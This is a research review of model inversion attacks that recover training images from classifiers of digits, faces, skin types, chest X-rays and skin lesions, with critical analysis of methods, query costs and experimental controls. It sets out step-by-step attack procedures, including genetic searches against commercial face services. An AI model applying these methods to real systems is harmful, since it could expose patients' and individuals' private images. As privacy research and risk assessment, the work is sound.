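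Isolating the effect of depth, or any other part of a design, requires changing it while holding the rest fixed. Koh, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *On the Vulnerability of Skip Connections to Model Inversion Attacks*, did this for skip connections, which are shortcuts that carry a layer's input past the next few layers. They removed the shortcuts from one stage of a network at a time, retrained it with the same settings, and accounted for any loss of accuracy. They then ran a white-box attack and counted how many recovered faces a separate classifier assigned to the right person.

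For unaltered networks of 34, 50, 101 and 152 layers, the results were 91%, 83%, 83% and 87%, so the deepest network was easier to invert than the two in the middle. Removing the shortcuts from the last stage of the 152-layer network lowered its result by 19 points to 68%, whereas the unaltered 34-layer and 152-layer networks differed by only 4 points. However, the attacker in these tests sends gradients through the target model itself, and the shortcuts help the gradients get through. GAMIN's gradients go through S, so shortcuts in T might not matter there.

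Depth also tends to go with compression. *Partitioning for Intrinsic Model Inversion Resistance in Collaborative Inference* (2025) rebuilt particular input photographs from the internal values at increasingly deep points in a 152-layer network. While the internal representation stayed the same size, going deeper did not reliably make the photographs harder to rebuild. Once the network had reduced the image to a 4 by 4 grid, each further block raised the error. This attack differs from class inversion, but the result is a reason to vary depth and compression separately. Among GAMIN's targets, compression cannot explain the gap between the perceptrons, since the small one compresses 784 pixels into 100 numbers and the large one into 200.

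The remaining possible explanation is that the surrogate S imitated the two-layer network badly. The cleanest test would be to drop S and train G on the gradients of T, which researchers can do with their own target models. If people then recognised the digits, S was the problem. If they still could not, the difficulty lies in T or in searching without an image prior. A quicker test is to send G's final images to T, which takes one query per image. Any image that T also labels a 4, but in which people see no 4, is a fooling image. If T gives a different label, S has misled G. The published results include S's labels for these images but not T's.

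When Dionysiou and colleagues used public pictures of handwritten letters to attack a convolutional network that was 99% accurate, people recognised 95% of the recovered digits. This strongly suggests that the digits were recoverable.

### What an attack costs

Each GAMIN attack, which recovers one digit, had a budget of 1,280,000 queries. Aïvodji and colleagues report that the M-global score reached its best value after 2,000 to 20,000 batches, with an average of 2,500, and that each round of training takes 128 queries. The average attack therefore used

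$$2{,}500 \times 128 = 320{,}000 \text{ queries}$$

At 70 milliseconds a query, this takes 22,400 seconds, or a little over six hours. Training the two networks adds almost no time if the attacker has a graphics processor.

The paper's batch counts are not fully consistent. It equates the budget of 1,280,000 queries with 20,000 batches of 64. But 20,000 rounds of 128 queries would use 2,560,000, twice the budget, so no attack could have run that long. If a batch means 64 queries throughout, the average attack used 160,000 queries and took about three hours.

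Both figures understate what the attack requires, because the attacker learns which generator was best only after using the whole query budget. That takes about 25 hours per digit, or more than ten days for all ten digits if the attacker sends queries one at a time. A smaller budget would probably have worked nearly as well, because the average attack reached its best score early. Sending queries in bulk would also save time.

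Aïvodji and colleagues compare GAMIN's six hours with the 50 to 80 days they cite for attacking a perceptron by slightly changing one pixel at a time. That estimate was for face images of 10,304 pixels, while MNIST images have 784. With the same number of search steps, the older method would take four to six days for a digit, so GAMIN is still faster, but by a much smaller factor.

GAMIN is slower than copying the model's weights when the target is a softmax regression. Tramèr and colleagues needed about one query per unknown weight to copy such a model. For this target, that is 7,850 queries, a fortieth of GAMIN's average, and takes about nine minutes. The attacker could then use the copied weights to recover all ten digits. This method assumes that the target is a softmax regression, but a wrong guess wastes only those nine minutes, so it makes sense to try it before running GAMIN.

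## What has been recovered from skin classifiers and from medical ones?

Aïvodji and colleagues also tried GAMIN on what they call skin classification models. These take a portrait photograph and sort the person in it into one of six skin colours, and they do not examine moles or diagnose anything.

Attackers have inverted classifiers of chest X-rays and rebuilt individual photographs of skin lesions, but always with more than query access. No published study appears to have used a GAN to invert a skin disease classifier through queries alone.

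### Portraits of parliamentarians

The six colours are the Fitzpatrick types, dermatologists' scale for grading skin from very pale to very dark. The portraits come from the Pilot Parliaments data set, which Joy Buolamwini compiled from official photographs of members of parliament in several countries. She used it to test how accurately commercial software recognises the sex of people with different skin colours. It holds 1,270 colour portraits labelled by sex and skin colour. Aïvodji and colleagues resized them to the same dimensions, which distorted some faces. They trained the target models on 1,079 portraits and kept the other 191 for testing.

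Of the designs used for digits, only the two convolutional networks learned this task well. The researchers kept softmax regression for comparison.

| Target model | Accuracy on training portraits | Accuracy on test portraits |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression | 43% | 33% |
| One-layer convolutional | 100% | 99% |
| Two-layer convolutional | 100% | 100% |
| Random guessing | 17% | 17% |

Softmax regression may have learned even less than its 33% accuracy suggests. If one skin type made up a third of the portraits, a model that always predicted that type would be just as accurate. Aïvodji and colleagues do not give the class sizes.

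The convolutional networks' accuracy is suspiciously high. The one-layer network made one or two mistakes on 191 new portraits, even though it was trained on only 1,079 and people can disagree about borderline Fitzpatrick types. The researchers do not explain this.

One possibility is that near-copies of training portraits ended up in the test set, for instance because someone made slightly altered versions of each picture before dividing the collection. The researchers checked for overfitting by comparing training accuracy with test accuracy, which would not reveal this. Another possibility is that the networks recognise the style of the portrait. Members of one parliament often pose in front of the same backdrop in similar clothes, and skin colour varies between parliaments. Testing the networks on parliaments absent from the training data would show whether they rely on such cues. If they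 do, an image recovered from them might show the clothes and backdrop typical of a class and nothing about skin.

### What GAMIN drew

Aïvodji and colleagues describe the recovered images as showing subtle but recognisable facial shapes. The images from the one-layer convolutional network were blurry and noisy and revealed little about the people in each class. Those from softmax regression had sharper contours, including the outlines of clothes. Even the middle of the picture, where the face is, showed no sign of skin colour, the only thing that distinguished the classes. The researchers conclude that the surrogate had learned decision boundaries based on contours.

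GAMIN's post-processing could explain the missing skin colour more simply. Its edge detector leaves only outlines, so an evenly lit cheek comes out blank whether it is pale or dark. If the published pictures went through this step, they would have lost the skin colour whatever the surrogate had learned. The attacker could check by averaging the generator's raw outputs for each class and comparing the colours at the centre of the averages. If the six averages ran from light to dark in the right order, the attack would have recovered skin colour.

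The images from softmax regression also did not approach the class mean, although the digit images had. The model's poor accuracy may be the reason. It misclassifies about two thirds of the portraits, so it has learned little about what the members of a class have in common, and an image that it scores highly need not resemble them.

These results are much weaker evidence than the digit results because nobody ran a recognition survey, and Aïvodji and colleagues give no fidelity or M-global scores for these attacks. Their claim that the shapes are recognisable therefore depends on their own judgement of a few pictures, and Dionysiou and colleagues disagree with it.

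Each class held about 180 training portraits on average, all of different people, so even a perfect recovery would not have been a portrait of any one person. Aïvodji and colleagues argue that the clothes alone might amount to a privacy breach, and they compare the leak to property inference. In the property inference attacks they cite, the attacker chooses a property in advance and trains many models, some on data with the property and some on data without it. The attacker then trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart and applies it to the target model. A GAMIN attacker chooses no property and has to notice one in the recovered picture. This needs less access and could reveal something unexpected, but it gives no error rate. Showing people the outlines and asking what the members of the class were wearing would have provided one.

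### Chest X-rays, with access to the weights

The best-documented inversions of medical classifiers use ChestX-Ray, a collection of 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients. Software assigned the labels by searching radiologists' reports for fourteen common diseases. Both studies described here used X-rays labelled with a disease as the private data and an 18-layer convolutional network as the target model. One set of public data was 20,000 X-rays from the same collection labelled "no finding".

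Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Pseudo Label-Guided Model Inversion Attack via Conditional Generative Adversarial Network*, introduced an attack called PLG-MI, which works in three steps:

1. The attacker runs every public X-ray through the target model. For each disease, the attacker keeps the 1,000 X-rays with the highest scores and gives them that disease as a provisional label, even though the patients may be healthy.
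2. The attacker trains a GAN on these X-rays. Its generator takes a disease label as well as a latent vector. It learns to make images that look real to the discriminator and that the target model assigns to the requested disease.
3. The attacker searches for the latent vector whose image the target model assigns most strongly to the disease, even after random cropping, rotation and colour changes. These changes help to weed out fooling images, whose scores often depend on fragile details.

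The first step needs only one query per public picture. The other two need the target model's gradients, and therefore its weights.

PLG-MI also changes what the search tries to maximise. Let l_c be the raw number that the target model computes for the chosen class before softmax. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to l_c is the class's score minus 1. At a score of 0.5 this is −0.5, but at 0.99 it is only −0.01, so the search almost stops once the model is confident. Yuan and colleagues instead minimise

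$$L = \max_{j \neq c} l_j - l_c$$

which is the gap between the chosen class and its strongest rival. The gradient with respect to l_c is then always −1, so the search keeps moving towards images that are more typical of the class.

Yuan and colleagues recovered ten X-rays per disease. A second classifier assigned 82% of them to the intended disease (the attack accuracy), compared with 7% for guessing among fourteen diseases. Attack accuracy was 80% when the public data were 21,165 images from a COVID-19 collection.

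Li, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Model Inversion Attacks Through Target-Specific Conditional Diffusion Models*, replaced the GAN with a diffusion model, which learns to turn noise into pictures by removing it in small steps. Their attack, Diff-MI, starts with the same provisional labels and then adjusts a few of the diffusion model's layers using the target model's gradients. To recover an image, the attacker starts from noise and changes the pixels so that the image is plausible for the disease under the diffusion model and the target model assigns it to that disease.

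Li and colleagues also reran three older attacks: PLG-MI, the 2019 attack from *The Secret Revealer*, and KED-MI, a GAN attack from 2021. One test used "no finding" X-rays as public data, and the other used 12,940 X-rays from another collection, CheXpert. The table lists the attack accuracy in each study.

| Attack | 2023 study, "no finding" | 2023 study, COVID-19 images | 2024 study, "no finding" | 2024 study, CheXpert |
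|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Secret Revealer* | not tested | not tested | 13.2% | 14.3% |
| KED-MI | 71% | 68% | 52.9% | 50.5% |
| PLG-MI | 82% | 80% | 37.4% | 34.0% |
| Diff-MI | not tested | not tested | 63.5% | 70.4% |

PLG-MI's accuracy with "no finding" X-rays fell from 82% in the first study to 37% in the second, and it dropped from first place to below KED-MI. KED-MI's accuracy also fell, by 18 points, which suggests that the 2024 test was harder overall. Li and colleagues limited each disease to 2,000 private images and recovered 100 images per disease instead of ten. They say that GAN attacks are very sensitive to their settings and need retuning for each new data set, which probably explains part of PLG-MI's fall. Neither of PLG-MI's scores is therefore a reliable estimate of how exposed an X-ray classifier is.

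The second classifier is another weak point because neither paper reports how often it labels real X-rays correctly. Its accuracy matters because software had extracted the disease labels from written reports. Both papers also read as if the researchers had trained it on the "no finding" X-rays, which could not have taught it fourteen diseases. This is probably a wording error, but it leaves the main measurement poorly described.

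Attack accuracy concerns the disease, not the patient. Li and colleagues' private set had 25,344 images, about 1,800 per disease. Both groups also used the second classifier's internal representation to measure how far each recovered X-ray was from the nearest private one with the same label. A small distance may only mean that both images look like a typical case. Neither group asked radiologists whether they could see the disease in the recovered X-rays, or tested whether anyone could match one to a patient.

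### Rebuilding one patient's image

*Medical Data Under Shadow Attacks via Hybrid Model Inversion* (Azhar, Thielen and Langlotz, 2025) seems to come closest to inverting a skin-disease classifier. It reconstructs individual medical images from the scores that a classifier gave them. Unlike GAMIN's attacker, its attacker knows the target model's architecture and has half of the data set from which the target's training images came. The attacker uses this half to train a shadow model, a stand-in for the target with the same architecture.

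The attacker takes the scores for a patient's picture, finds the pictures in their own half that received the most similar scores from the shadow model, and averages them. For skin lesions, averaging five worked best. The attacker then adjusts the average over 500 steps to bring the shadow model's scores for it closer to the patient's. Another network, also trained on the attacker's half, turns this image and the scores into the reconstruction.

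Azhar and colleagues tested the attack on six kinds of medical image and measured structural similarity, which compares brightness, contrast and structure and equals 1 for identical pictures. Chest X-rays scored highest, at 0.70, and skin lesions lowest, at 0.55. The researchers caution that this measure can be misleading for medical images.

Most of the detail in a reconstructed lesion must come from the attacker's own pictures, because the classifier returns only seven scores, one per diagnosis, while a 224 by 224 pixel colour image has 150,528 values. The researchers' preliminary tests on handwritten digits support this. Adjusting an image that started as random noise gave a similarity of 0.25, while starting from an average of pictures with similar scores gave 0.70.

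The skin images came from HAM10000, a public collection of 10,015 close-up photographs taken at a clinic in Austria and a practice in Australia. It includes several photographs of some lesions. *CAMEO* (2026), a study of fairness in skin diagnosis, divides the collection so that no lesion appears in both the training and test data. Azhar and colleagues describe only a random division into halves, which could put photographs of the same lesion in both. If the attacker had another photograph of the victim's lesion, the reconstruction would look better than a real attacker could expect.

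A skin classifier trained only on the reconstructed lesions could not tell diseases apart. It scored 0.48 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing, while one trained on the full set of real images scored 0.91. Adding the reconstructions to the attacker's real images raised the score from 0.80 to 0.85.

The lesion results lack a comparison with other patients' pictures, which matters because two photographs of moles may be quite similar anyway. Subbanna, Wilms and colleagues (2021) made this comparison for brain scans in *An Analysis of the Vulnerability of Two Common Deep Learning-Based Medical Image…*. They attacked networks that mark out the parts of a brain, assuming the attacker already had the network's compressed internal representation of each scan. For the more exposed of two network designs, 30 of 40 rebuilt scans resembled the right original more than any other patient's scan. This is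 much clearer evidence of risk to individuals than a similarity score alone, although the attacker also had far more information than a list of output scores.

Attackers who have a model's weights can sometimes recover training images from them. *Reconstructing Training Images from Foundation Model Parameters in the Healthcare Domain* tested this on sixteen foundation models, which are large general models that developers adapt to particular tasks. The first stage of the attack recovers the model's internal representation of a training image, and the second turns that representation into a picture. On average, the first stage worked better for X-rays than for images of tissue samples or eyes.

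### What a class image of a lesion could show

An attacker with only query access could probably invert a dermatology classifier by combining existing methods and data. In *Assessing Risk of Stealing Proprietary Models for Medical Imaging Tasks*, Raj, Swaika and colleagues (2025) copied classifiers of gallbladder cancer and COVID-19 with a limited number of queries, using substitute images instead of the private ones. An attacker could run a white-box inversion on such a copy, as Tramèr and colleagues did with faces. Public pictures of lesions are available for training a generator, and *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026) describes one trained on 584 melanomas and 8,760 benign lesions.

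An image recovered from a dermatology classifier would usually be harmless, because each class is a diagnosis that many patients share, whereas a face recogniser has one class per person. A recovered melanoma would show roughly what melanomas look like, as any textbook does. The 584 melanomas in that study are all the melanomas in ISIC 2020, a public collection of 33,126 images. Some developers define broader classes. *CAMEO* merges HAM10000's seven diagnoses into melanoma and everything else, and an average of the six conditions in the second class would be even less informative.

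If the recovered image approached the class mean, a distinctive mark such as a tattoo would disappear from the image of a large class. Suppose one patient's tattoo is 150 brightness levels darker than the surrounding skin, on a scale of 0 to 255. In a class of 584 images, it darkens the average by about a quarter of a level, which is too little to see. In a class of five, it darkens the average by 30 levels, and its outline would probably be visible. Small classes are also riskier because clinics often photograph a lesion more than once, so twenty photographs of a rare diagnosis may show only a few patients. Subbanna and colleagues point out that even a blurred scan may identify someone with a rare tumour.

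An attack that maximises the score for melanoma searches for whatever features the classifier uses to separate melanomas from other lesions, so the recovered image may differ from the class mean and include features that are not part of the disease. Doctors sometimes place a ruler beside a lesion or mark the skin with ink. If they do this more often when they suspect cancer, the classifier may learn to treat the ruler as a sign of melanoma, and the recovered image may contain one. That would reveal how a clinic takes its photographs, much as GAMIN's outlines may have revealed what parliamentarians wear. The skin around the lesion could also show that nearly all the patients were pale. The attack is less likely to recover a tattoo that only one patient has, because the classifier would have to have memorised that patient's picture.

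Membership inference is a more direct threat to individual patients. Researchers in Munich and Potsdam attacked models trained on seven medical data sets, which included images, heart recordings and health records. The attacks failed on much of the data, but the Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML, 2026) reports that they linked some patients to a model with almost complete certainty. Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought* reports that patients from under-represented minority groups were especially common among the most exposed. In dermatology, these could include people with dark skin, who appear in few pictures in the public collections. If developers trained a model only on people with a particular disease, linking a patient to it also reveals the diagnosis.

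## How much of a recovered image comes from public pictures?

The attackers who recovered chest X-rays and skin lesions started with medical pictures of their own. In nearly all inversion attacks since GAMIN, the attacker has similar help, usually public images of the kind the target model classifies. These attacks recover far more recognisable images than GAMIN did, but the results are harder to interpret, because a realistic nose, for example, may come from the public photographs rather than the private ones.

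### Running the classifier backwards

Yang and colleagues use the public pictures to train an inverse network, which takes confidence scores as input and produces an image. The attacker sends every public picture to the target model, records the scores, and adjusts the inverse network until it can rebuild each picture from its scores. If a is a public picture, T the target model and R the inverse network, training looks for

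$$\min_R \; \mathbb{E}_a \, \lVert R(\mathrm{trunc}_m(T(a))) - a \rVert$$

Here trunc_m keeps the m largest scores and sets the others to zero. This prepares the inverse network for services that return only a few top classes. For class inversion, m is 1. After training, the attacker gives the network a score of 1 for the chosen person and 0 for everyone else, and it outputs the recovered face.

Yang and colleagues tested this on a classifier that recognises 530 people. Their public set was 195,727 celebrity photographs from the CelebA collection, excluding everyone the classifier could recognise. They judged the recovered faces highly recognisable, with individual features such as beards. But the faces all looked straight ahead, although the private photographs showed people from many angles. The pose probably came from the public photographs, which the researchers had deliberately chosen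 to be mostly frontal.

The fewer scores the classifier returned, the more the inverse network relied on a typical face from the public pictures. When it rebuilt one side-view photograph from the 10 or 50 highest scores, it produced a frontal face, but with 100 scores it produced a face turned to the side.

The choice of public pictures also mattered. An inverse network trained on five of the ten digits could rebuild the other five fairly accurately, but one trained on CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles did poorly on both digits and faces. Public pictures helped even an attacker who already had the classifier's training photographs. Adding CelebA to those photographs cut the average error on new photographs from 0.107 to 0.008. One possible reason is that a classifier is nearly certain about its training pictures, so their scores vary too little for the inverse network to learn much from them.

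Dionysiou and colleagues argue that this method produces an average of all the public pictures that received a given score. They ran it against a classifier of 40 people, and several of the recovered faces looked much alike. The eight images they published looked like faces, but the target model gave the intended person a score below 0.02 for each, less than the 0.025 that an even split among 40 people would give.

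### Attacks that need the classifier's weights

In 2018, Kusano and Sakuma combined a GAN, auxiliary images and the classifier in their classifier-to-generator attack. The discriminator compares generated images with the auxiliary ones, which keeps them realistic, while the classifier steers the generator towards the requested class. Their attacker has obtained the classifier itself, for example from a phone that runs it offline, so this is not an attack through queries alone. The quality of its images depends on an overlap between the auxiliary images and the private ones, as Wang and Kurz (2021) point out in *Reconstructing Training Data from Diverse ML Models by Ensemble Inversion*, so a good picture is weak evidence of a leak where the two sets overlap.

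Chaplygin and Chacksfield (2018), in *A Method for Restoring the Training Set Distribution in an Image Classifier*, used auxiliary images that were nothing like the classifier's training data. The classifier recognised 1,000 kinds of everyday objects and animals. The auxiliary set was about 2,800 photographs of body-wear, because they worked for a clothing company that wanted new prints. Their generator altered a picture of a garment until the classifier classified it as, for instance, a goldfish.

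The results looked like clothing photographs in style but contained recognizable goldfish. The Labrador pictures also included grass and tree-like shapes, presumably because the classifier had learned to associate them with Labradors. The contributions of the public pictures and the classifier are easy to tell apart here, because the generator could hardly have learned to draw a Labrador on grass from pictures of clothing. When the public and private pictures are both faces, nobody can separate the two contributions by eye.

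The attack in *The Secret Revealer* established the approach that most later face attacks follow. The attacker first trains a GAN on public faces, then freezes it and searches for the latent vector whose image best fits the chosen person:

$$\hat{z} = \arg\min_z \; \bigl[ -\log P_T(y \mid G(z)) - \tfrac{1}{\lambda} D(G(z)) \bigr]$$

P_T(y | G(z)) is the target model's score for person y on the generated image. D(G(z)) is the discriminator's rating of how real the image looks, and it keeps the search away from implausible faces. The researchers set λ to 100, so the target model's score dominates. They ran 1,500 steps of gradient descent from each of five random starting vectors and kept the result that the target model scored highest for that person.

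GAMIN trains its generator from scratch for each class. Here the search changes only z, so it can reach only images the generator can produce. *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) credits this restriction with making the recovered images much clearer and more meaningful. Both the search and the GAN's training need the target model's gradients. The training includes a term that spreads the generated images apart in the target's internal representation.

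The private set was 30,000 photographs of 1,000 people in CelebA, and the public set showed other people from the same collection. For three target networks, a second classifier, 96% accurate on the private people, assigned 28%, 44% and 46% of the recovered faces to the right person. Guessing would give 0.1%. The older search over pixels scored 0%, although the target networks assigned its meaningless images to the right people.

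### Searching with queries

Deep-BMI, the attack by Dionysiou and colleagues, also searches a generator but needs only the target model's score for the chosen class. Its generator is the decoder of a variational autoencoder. The encoder compresses each public picture into 20 numbers, and the decoder rebuilds the picture from them. Training also arranges the codes so that random sets of 20 numbers decode into plausible pictures. This training requires no queries to the target model.

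The attacker then varies the 20 numbers, sends each decoded image to the target model and keeps the changes that raise the score. Dionysiou and colleagues compared six ways of doing this. Adaptive hill climbing needed the fewest queries for a single class. It adjusts one number at a time and changes its step size based on which steps have raised the score. MAP-Elites, an evolutionary method, keeps the best image found so far for every class and makes new candidates by altering and combining the stored ones. The target model returns a score for every class with each query, so one run covers all the classes. A variant, CVT-MAP-Elites, also divides the space of codes into 100 regions and keeps the best image per class in each, which gives up to 100 different images of each class.

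The public pictures were handwritten letters for the digit experiment and greyscale CelebA photographs for the face experiment. The target face model was trained to recognise 40 people from seven photographs of each. The researchers asked 22 people to name the recovered digits and to match each recovered face to one of five photographs, or to answer that the person was not in any of them.

| Search method | Queries for digits | Digits recognised | Queries for faces | Faces recognised |
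|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive hill climbing | 388 for one digit | 98% | 230 for one person | 71% |
| MAP-Elites | 20,000 for all ten | 100% | 10,000 for all 40 | 46% |
| CVT-MAP-Elites | 20,000 for all ten | 100% | 10,000 for all 40 | 78% |

These percentages are based on only three recoveries per method, which the researchers chose at random. The 98% for digits is 65 correct answers out of 66. The face results are consistent with 63 answers, so 78% would be 49 correct. Those answers concern at most three of the 40 people, so the ranking of the methods on faces could easily change with another selection.

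The face test was also easier than identifying somebody, because the wrong options were random people from the same collection. A recovered picture that showed only glasses and a beard might be enough to pick the right person. Still, participants matched all the real photographs the researchers included as a check, and when the right person was absent, they noticed 67% of the time.

GAMIN's volunteers recognised 21% and 27% of the digits from its two convolutional networks. The two studies are not strictly comparable. They attacked different networks and asked different people. GAMIN's survey covered all ten digits for each target, while Deep-BMI's covered three recoveries for each search method. GAMIN's post-processing reduced its images to outlines, while participants judging CVT-MAP-Elites saw five versions of each class. These differences are unlikely to explain a gap of 70 points or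 more. But Deep-BMI used both public letters and a different search, so we cannot tell from this comparison how much the letters contributed.

### Measuring what the letters added

Wang and Kurz attacked a digit classifier with and without public pictures of handwritten letters. In both versions, a generator learns to make images that the target model assigns to the requested digit. The version with letters adds a discriminator, which pushes the images to look like handwriting. Wang and Kurz then trained a separate classifier on other digits and counted how many of 10,000 generated images it assigned to the intended digit.

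They also varied how much the attacker could learn from the target. One added loss rewarded images that the target classified decisively, and a second rewarded images that produced large values before softmax. In another version, the attacker had four separate digit classifiers, each trained on a different quarter of the data. All versions use the models' internals, so none is a query-only attack.

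| What the attacker used | Without letters | With letters | Gain from letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 21% | 80% | 59 points |
| One classifier, additional losses | 62% | 85% | 23 points |
| Four classifiers, additional losses | 90% | 90% | none |

Public pictures therefore contribute no fixed share of a recovered image. They made up for what the attacker failed to extract from the classifier, and added nothing when the attacker extracted enough. An attacker limited to queries is usually closer to the first row. These results are for digits. In the experiments with faces, Wang and Kurz found recognisable features without public pictures, but the images were coarse and accuracy was lower than with public pictures.

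They also found that making the recovered faces more realistic can make them a worse likeness. When they reduced the weight on looking like a real photograph, the faces became less photographic, but the second classifier assigned more of them to the right person.

### When the prior is wrong

Training on letters may have made digits easy for Deep-BMI to recover. A handwritten O is nearly a 0, an S is nearly a 5 and a Z is nearly a 2, so the decoder can already draw several digits. Participants recognised 86% of the digits even when the attacker decoded 100,000 random codes and kept the image with the highest score, without any directed search. In that version, the classifier only helped to choose among shapes the decoder supplied.

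Deep-BMI lost this advantage when its decoder was trained only on pictures of clothes. Its search returned the fooling images, which scored 0.9999 for every digit but did not look like digits. The inverse network of Yang and colleagues, trained on the same pictures, reached scores between 0.26 and 0.86, and its images did not look like digits either.

Deep-BMI failed because the classifier affects its picture only through 20 numbers, which select one of the images that the decoder can produce. The decoder was trained only on public pictures. If it can produce only clothes, the attack returns the garment that the classifier most confidently classifies as a 3. Chaplygin and Chacksfield could produce a goldfish from pictures of body-wear because the classifier continued to guide their generator's training during the attack, so the generator was not limited to garments.

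A frozen generator trained on faces has the same limitation in a less obvious form. It always returns a face, even when the classifier's outputs reveal almost nothing about the person. The generator could already produce skin, hair and two eyes in the right places before the first query.

### A control that separates the two

The most direct control is to attack a second classifier trained without the person's photographs. Suppose class 7 of the target model was trained on photographs of Anna. The researcher trains another model with the same design, settings and data, except that class 7 uses photographs of somebody else, then attacks class 7 of both models with the same generator, starting codes and number of queries.

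Volunteers see the recovered faces from both models in random order and try to match each one to a photograph, with Anna among the options. If they match 70% of the first model's faces to Anna and 25% of the second's, the classifier's training on Anna accounts for 45 percentage points. The other 25 points reflect guessing, the limits of the survey and whatever the generator would produce for anyone. For digits, the second model could learn another symbol in place of the 3, and the researcher would count how often people still read the recovered image as a 3.

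The experiment needs many people, since with only one the stranger might happen to look like Anna. It also needs several separately trained models of each kind, because training varies from run to run. Researchers can run it because they train their own target models, but an outside attacker cannot, and so has no way to tell which features of a recovered face to trust.

*The Secret Revealer* includes a baseline that generates faces from public data without using the target model. Its attack accuracy was 0% for all three networks, compared with 28% to 46% for the full attack, so the full attack's identifications must depend partly on the target model. The baseline did much better on general traits. The researchers chose traits that about half the people had, and used another classifier to check whether each recovered face matched the person on each trait.

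| Trait | Public data alone | With the target model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses | 78% | 90% | 12 points |
| Moustache | 70% | 88% | 18 points |
| Bushy eyebrows | 65% | 76% | 11 points |
| Blond hair | 64% | 78% | 14 points |
| Young | 61% | 70% | 9 points |
| Male | 51% | 74% | 23 points |

The target model contributed more to recovering the person's sex than to recovering glasses, although the full attack got sex right only 74% of the time and glasses 90%. Without the baseline, the figure for glasses would look like the most serious leak in the table. This baseline is weaker than a second classifier because it involves no search, so it cannot show whether optimising against any face classifier, whoever's faces it was trained on, tends to produce certain traits.

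### How an attacker finds suitable pictures

Yang and colleagues and Dionysiou and colleagues chose their public sets knowing what the target model recognised, but the match does not have to be exact. In *The Secret Revealer*, cutting the number of people in the public set from 1,000 to 100 lowered attack accuracy by only 6 or 7 points, from about 80%. Accuracy fell further, to between 48% and 56%, when the public photographs came from another collection, in which more people wore sunglasses. Rotating those faces to level the eyes and cropping out the background raised accuracy to between 66% and 70%. These scores are much higher than the 28% to 46% for faces recovered without such a photograph, apparently because the attacker in this test also had the person's photograph with the middle of the face blocked out.

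Liu, Jiang and Lin (2024), in *Breaking the Black-Box*, observe that earlier black-box attacks assumed the public and private pictures had the same distribution, and they designed an attack for cases where they differ. *Patch-MI* (2023) depends less on this match because it builds images from small patches of the public pictures. Patches can be useful even when whole pictures are not, since a curved edge on a sleeve may also serve as part of a digit.

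An attacker who does not know what the model recognises has to find that out first. Gu and Chen (2022), in *GAN-based Domain Inference Attack*, assume that this attacker knows only the image size and the format of the output, and has several collections of pictures to choose from. Their method ranks the collections:

1. The attacker trains a GAN on each collection and keeps a copy of it.
2. The attacker continues training the copy with an additional loss, which rewards images that the target model classifies confidently, whatever the class.
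3. The attacker measures how much the generated images have changed. If the collection resembles the private data, the target model should already be fairly confident about them, so they should change little.
4. The collection whose images changed least becomes the public set.

The additional loss is the score term from *The Secret Revealer*, but with the model's top class instead of a chosen person. Training the GAN on this loss requires a gradient through the target model. Gu and Chen call the target a black box, but an attacker who can only query it would have to estimate that gradient.

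Researchers tested the method on eight image collections, including digits, letters, clothes, faces and CIFAR-10. Each in turn supplied the private data while the other seven were the candidates. The researchers checked the method's rankings against distances computed directly between the collections. The method did better on simple pictures such as digits and letters than on CIFAR-10, probably because the GANs could not generate good CIFAR-10 images. The method can only choose from what the attacker has collected, so it will rank something first even if none of the candidates is suitable.

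Gu and Chen also report that using the top-ranked collection raised the accuracy of an inversion attack by up to about 30 points. However, the target model judged whether the recovered images belonged to the right class, and Deep-BMI's clothing images would count as perfect digits by the same test. The agreement between the rankings and the measured distances is better evidence that the method finds similar pictures.

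Attackers may not need to collect any pictures. In *Data-Free Model-Related Attacks* (2025), the attacker uses an image generator such as DALL-E to make suitable pictures and sends them to the target model. The generated pictures may be distributed differently from the private ones, so the attacker uses the model's outputs as clues to the private distribution. The approach relies on the wide range of pictures used to train such generators, which the paper puts at 400 million captioned images for DALL-E. The attacker still has to know roughly what the model recognises to request suitable pictures, and domain inference could supply that knowledge.

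Such generators also make it harder to tell where a recovered face came from. Researchers who use CelebA can remove everyone who appears in the private set, as Yang and colleagues did. Nobody outside the company can do that for 400 million images from the internet, so a generator may already have learned the face of a well-known person whom the attack then appears to recover. The control with a second classifier still works in this case, because both attacks use the same generator and any face it had already learned can appear in either.

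## How do later attacks find a person's face with fewer queries?

Most attacks that start from a public generator target face classifiers, because each class is one person. *MIRROR* (An, Tao and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of access control, where an attacker could disguise himself as the person whose face he recovered. Faces are also convenient for research because large public collections label photographs by person, so researchers can train the target model on some people and the generator on others. Researchers can also download ready-made face generators and classifiers.

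Deep-BMI found a face with 230 queries, but its target model recognised only 40 people. Researchers now attack models that recognise up to 10,575 people, and a candidate face may resemble many of them.

### Breeding faces

MIRROR, by An and colleagues, searches the latent space of StyleGAN, a generator that makes high-resolution faces. In an ordinary GAN, faces with similar features are scattered across the latent space, so a search easily gets stuck. StyleGAN first uses a small mapping network to turn the random vector z into a second vector, w. MIRROR searches among the w vectors because faces with similar features lie closer together there.

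Some values of w that the mapping network would hardly ever produce give distorted faces, which the target model may still score highly. To avoid these values, the attacker uses the vector just before the network's last operation, where each number follows a bell curve. The attacker measures each number's mean and standard deviation from random samples, and clips every candidate to within one standard deviation of the mean.

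With the weights, the attacker can follow gradients through this space. Without them, MIRROR uses a genetic algorithm:

1. The attacker sends random generated faces to the target model and keeps those with the highest scores for the chosen person.
2. To make a new face, the attacker draws two parents from this group at random, giving higher-scoring faces a better chance.
3. Each number in the child's w comes from one parent or the other. If the parents score 0.3 and 0.1, the first supplies each number with probability 0.75.
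4. The attacker makes small random changes to the child, clips it and queries the target model for its score.
5. The best face always survives into the next generation. The search stops when its score passes a threshold or the generations run out.

An and colleagues tried this on two commercial services, Microsoft Azure and Clarifai. They uploaded photographs of eight people to each service, which then classified new pictures as one of the eight. Both services assigned every recovered face to the right person, but a separate classifier identified three of the eight correctly (37.5%). The attack on Azure took about 2,000 queries, far fewer than MIRROR needs against large classifiers, presumably because the service had to distinguish only eight people.

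The MIRROR paper also compares its attack with a baseline that does no search and simply picks, from CelebA's photographs of other people, the one that the target model scores highest for the chosen person. This baseline did better than the earlier inversion attacks in most of the paper's tests, but MIRROR's search still improved the likeness. When participants saw both pictures beside a real photograph of the person, about 69% preferred MIRROR's, where 50% would mean no difference.

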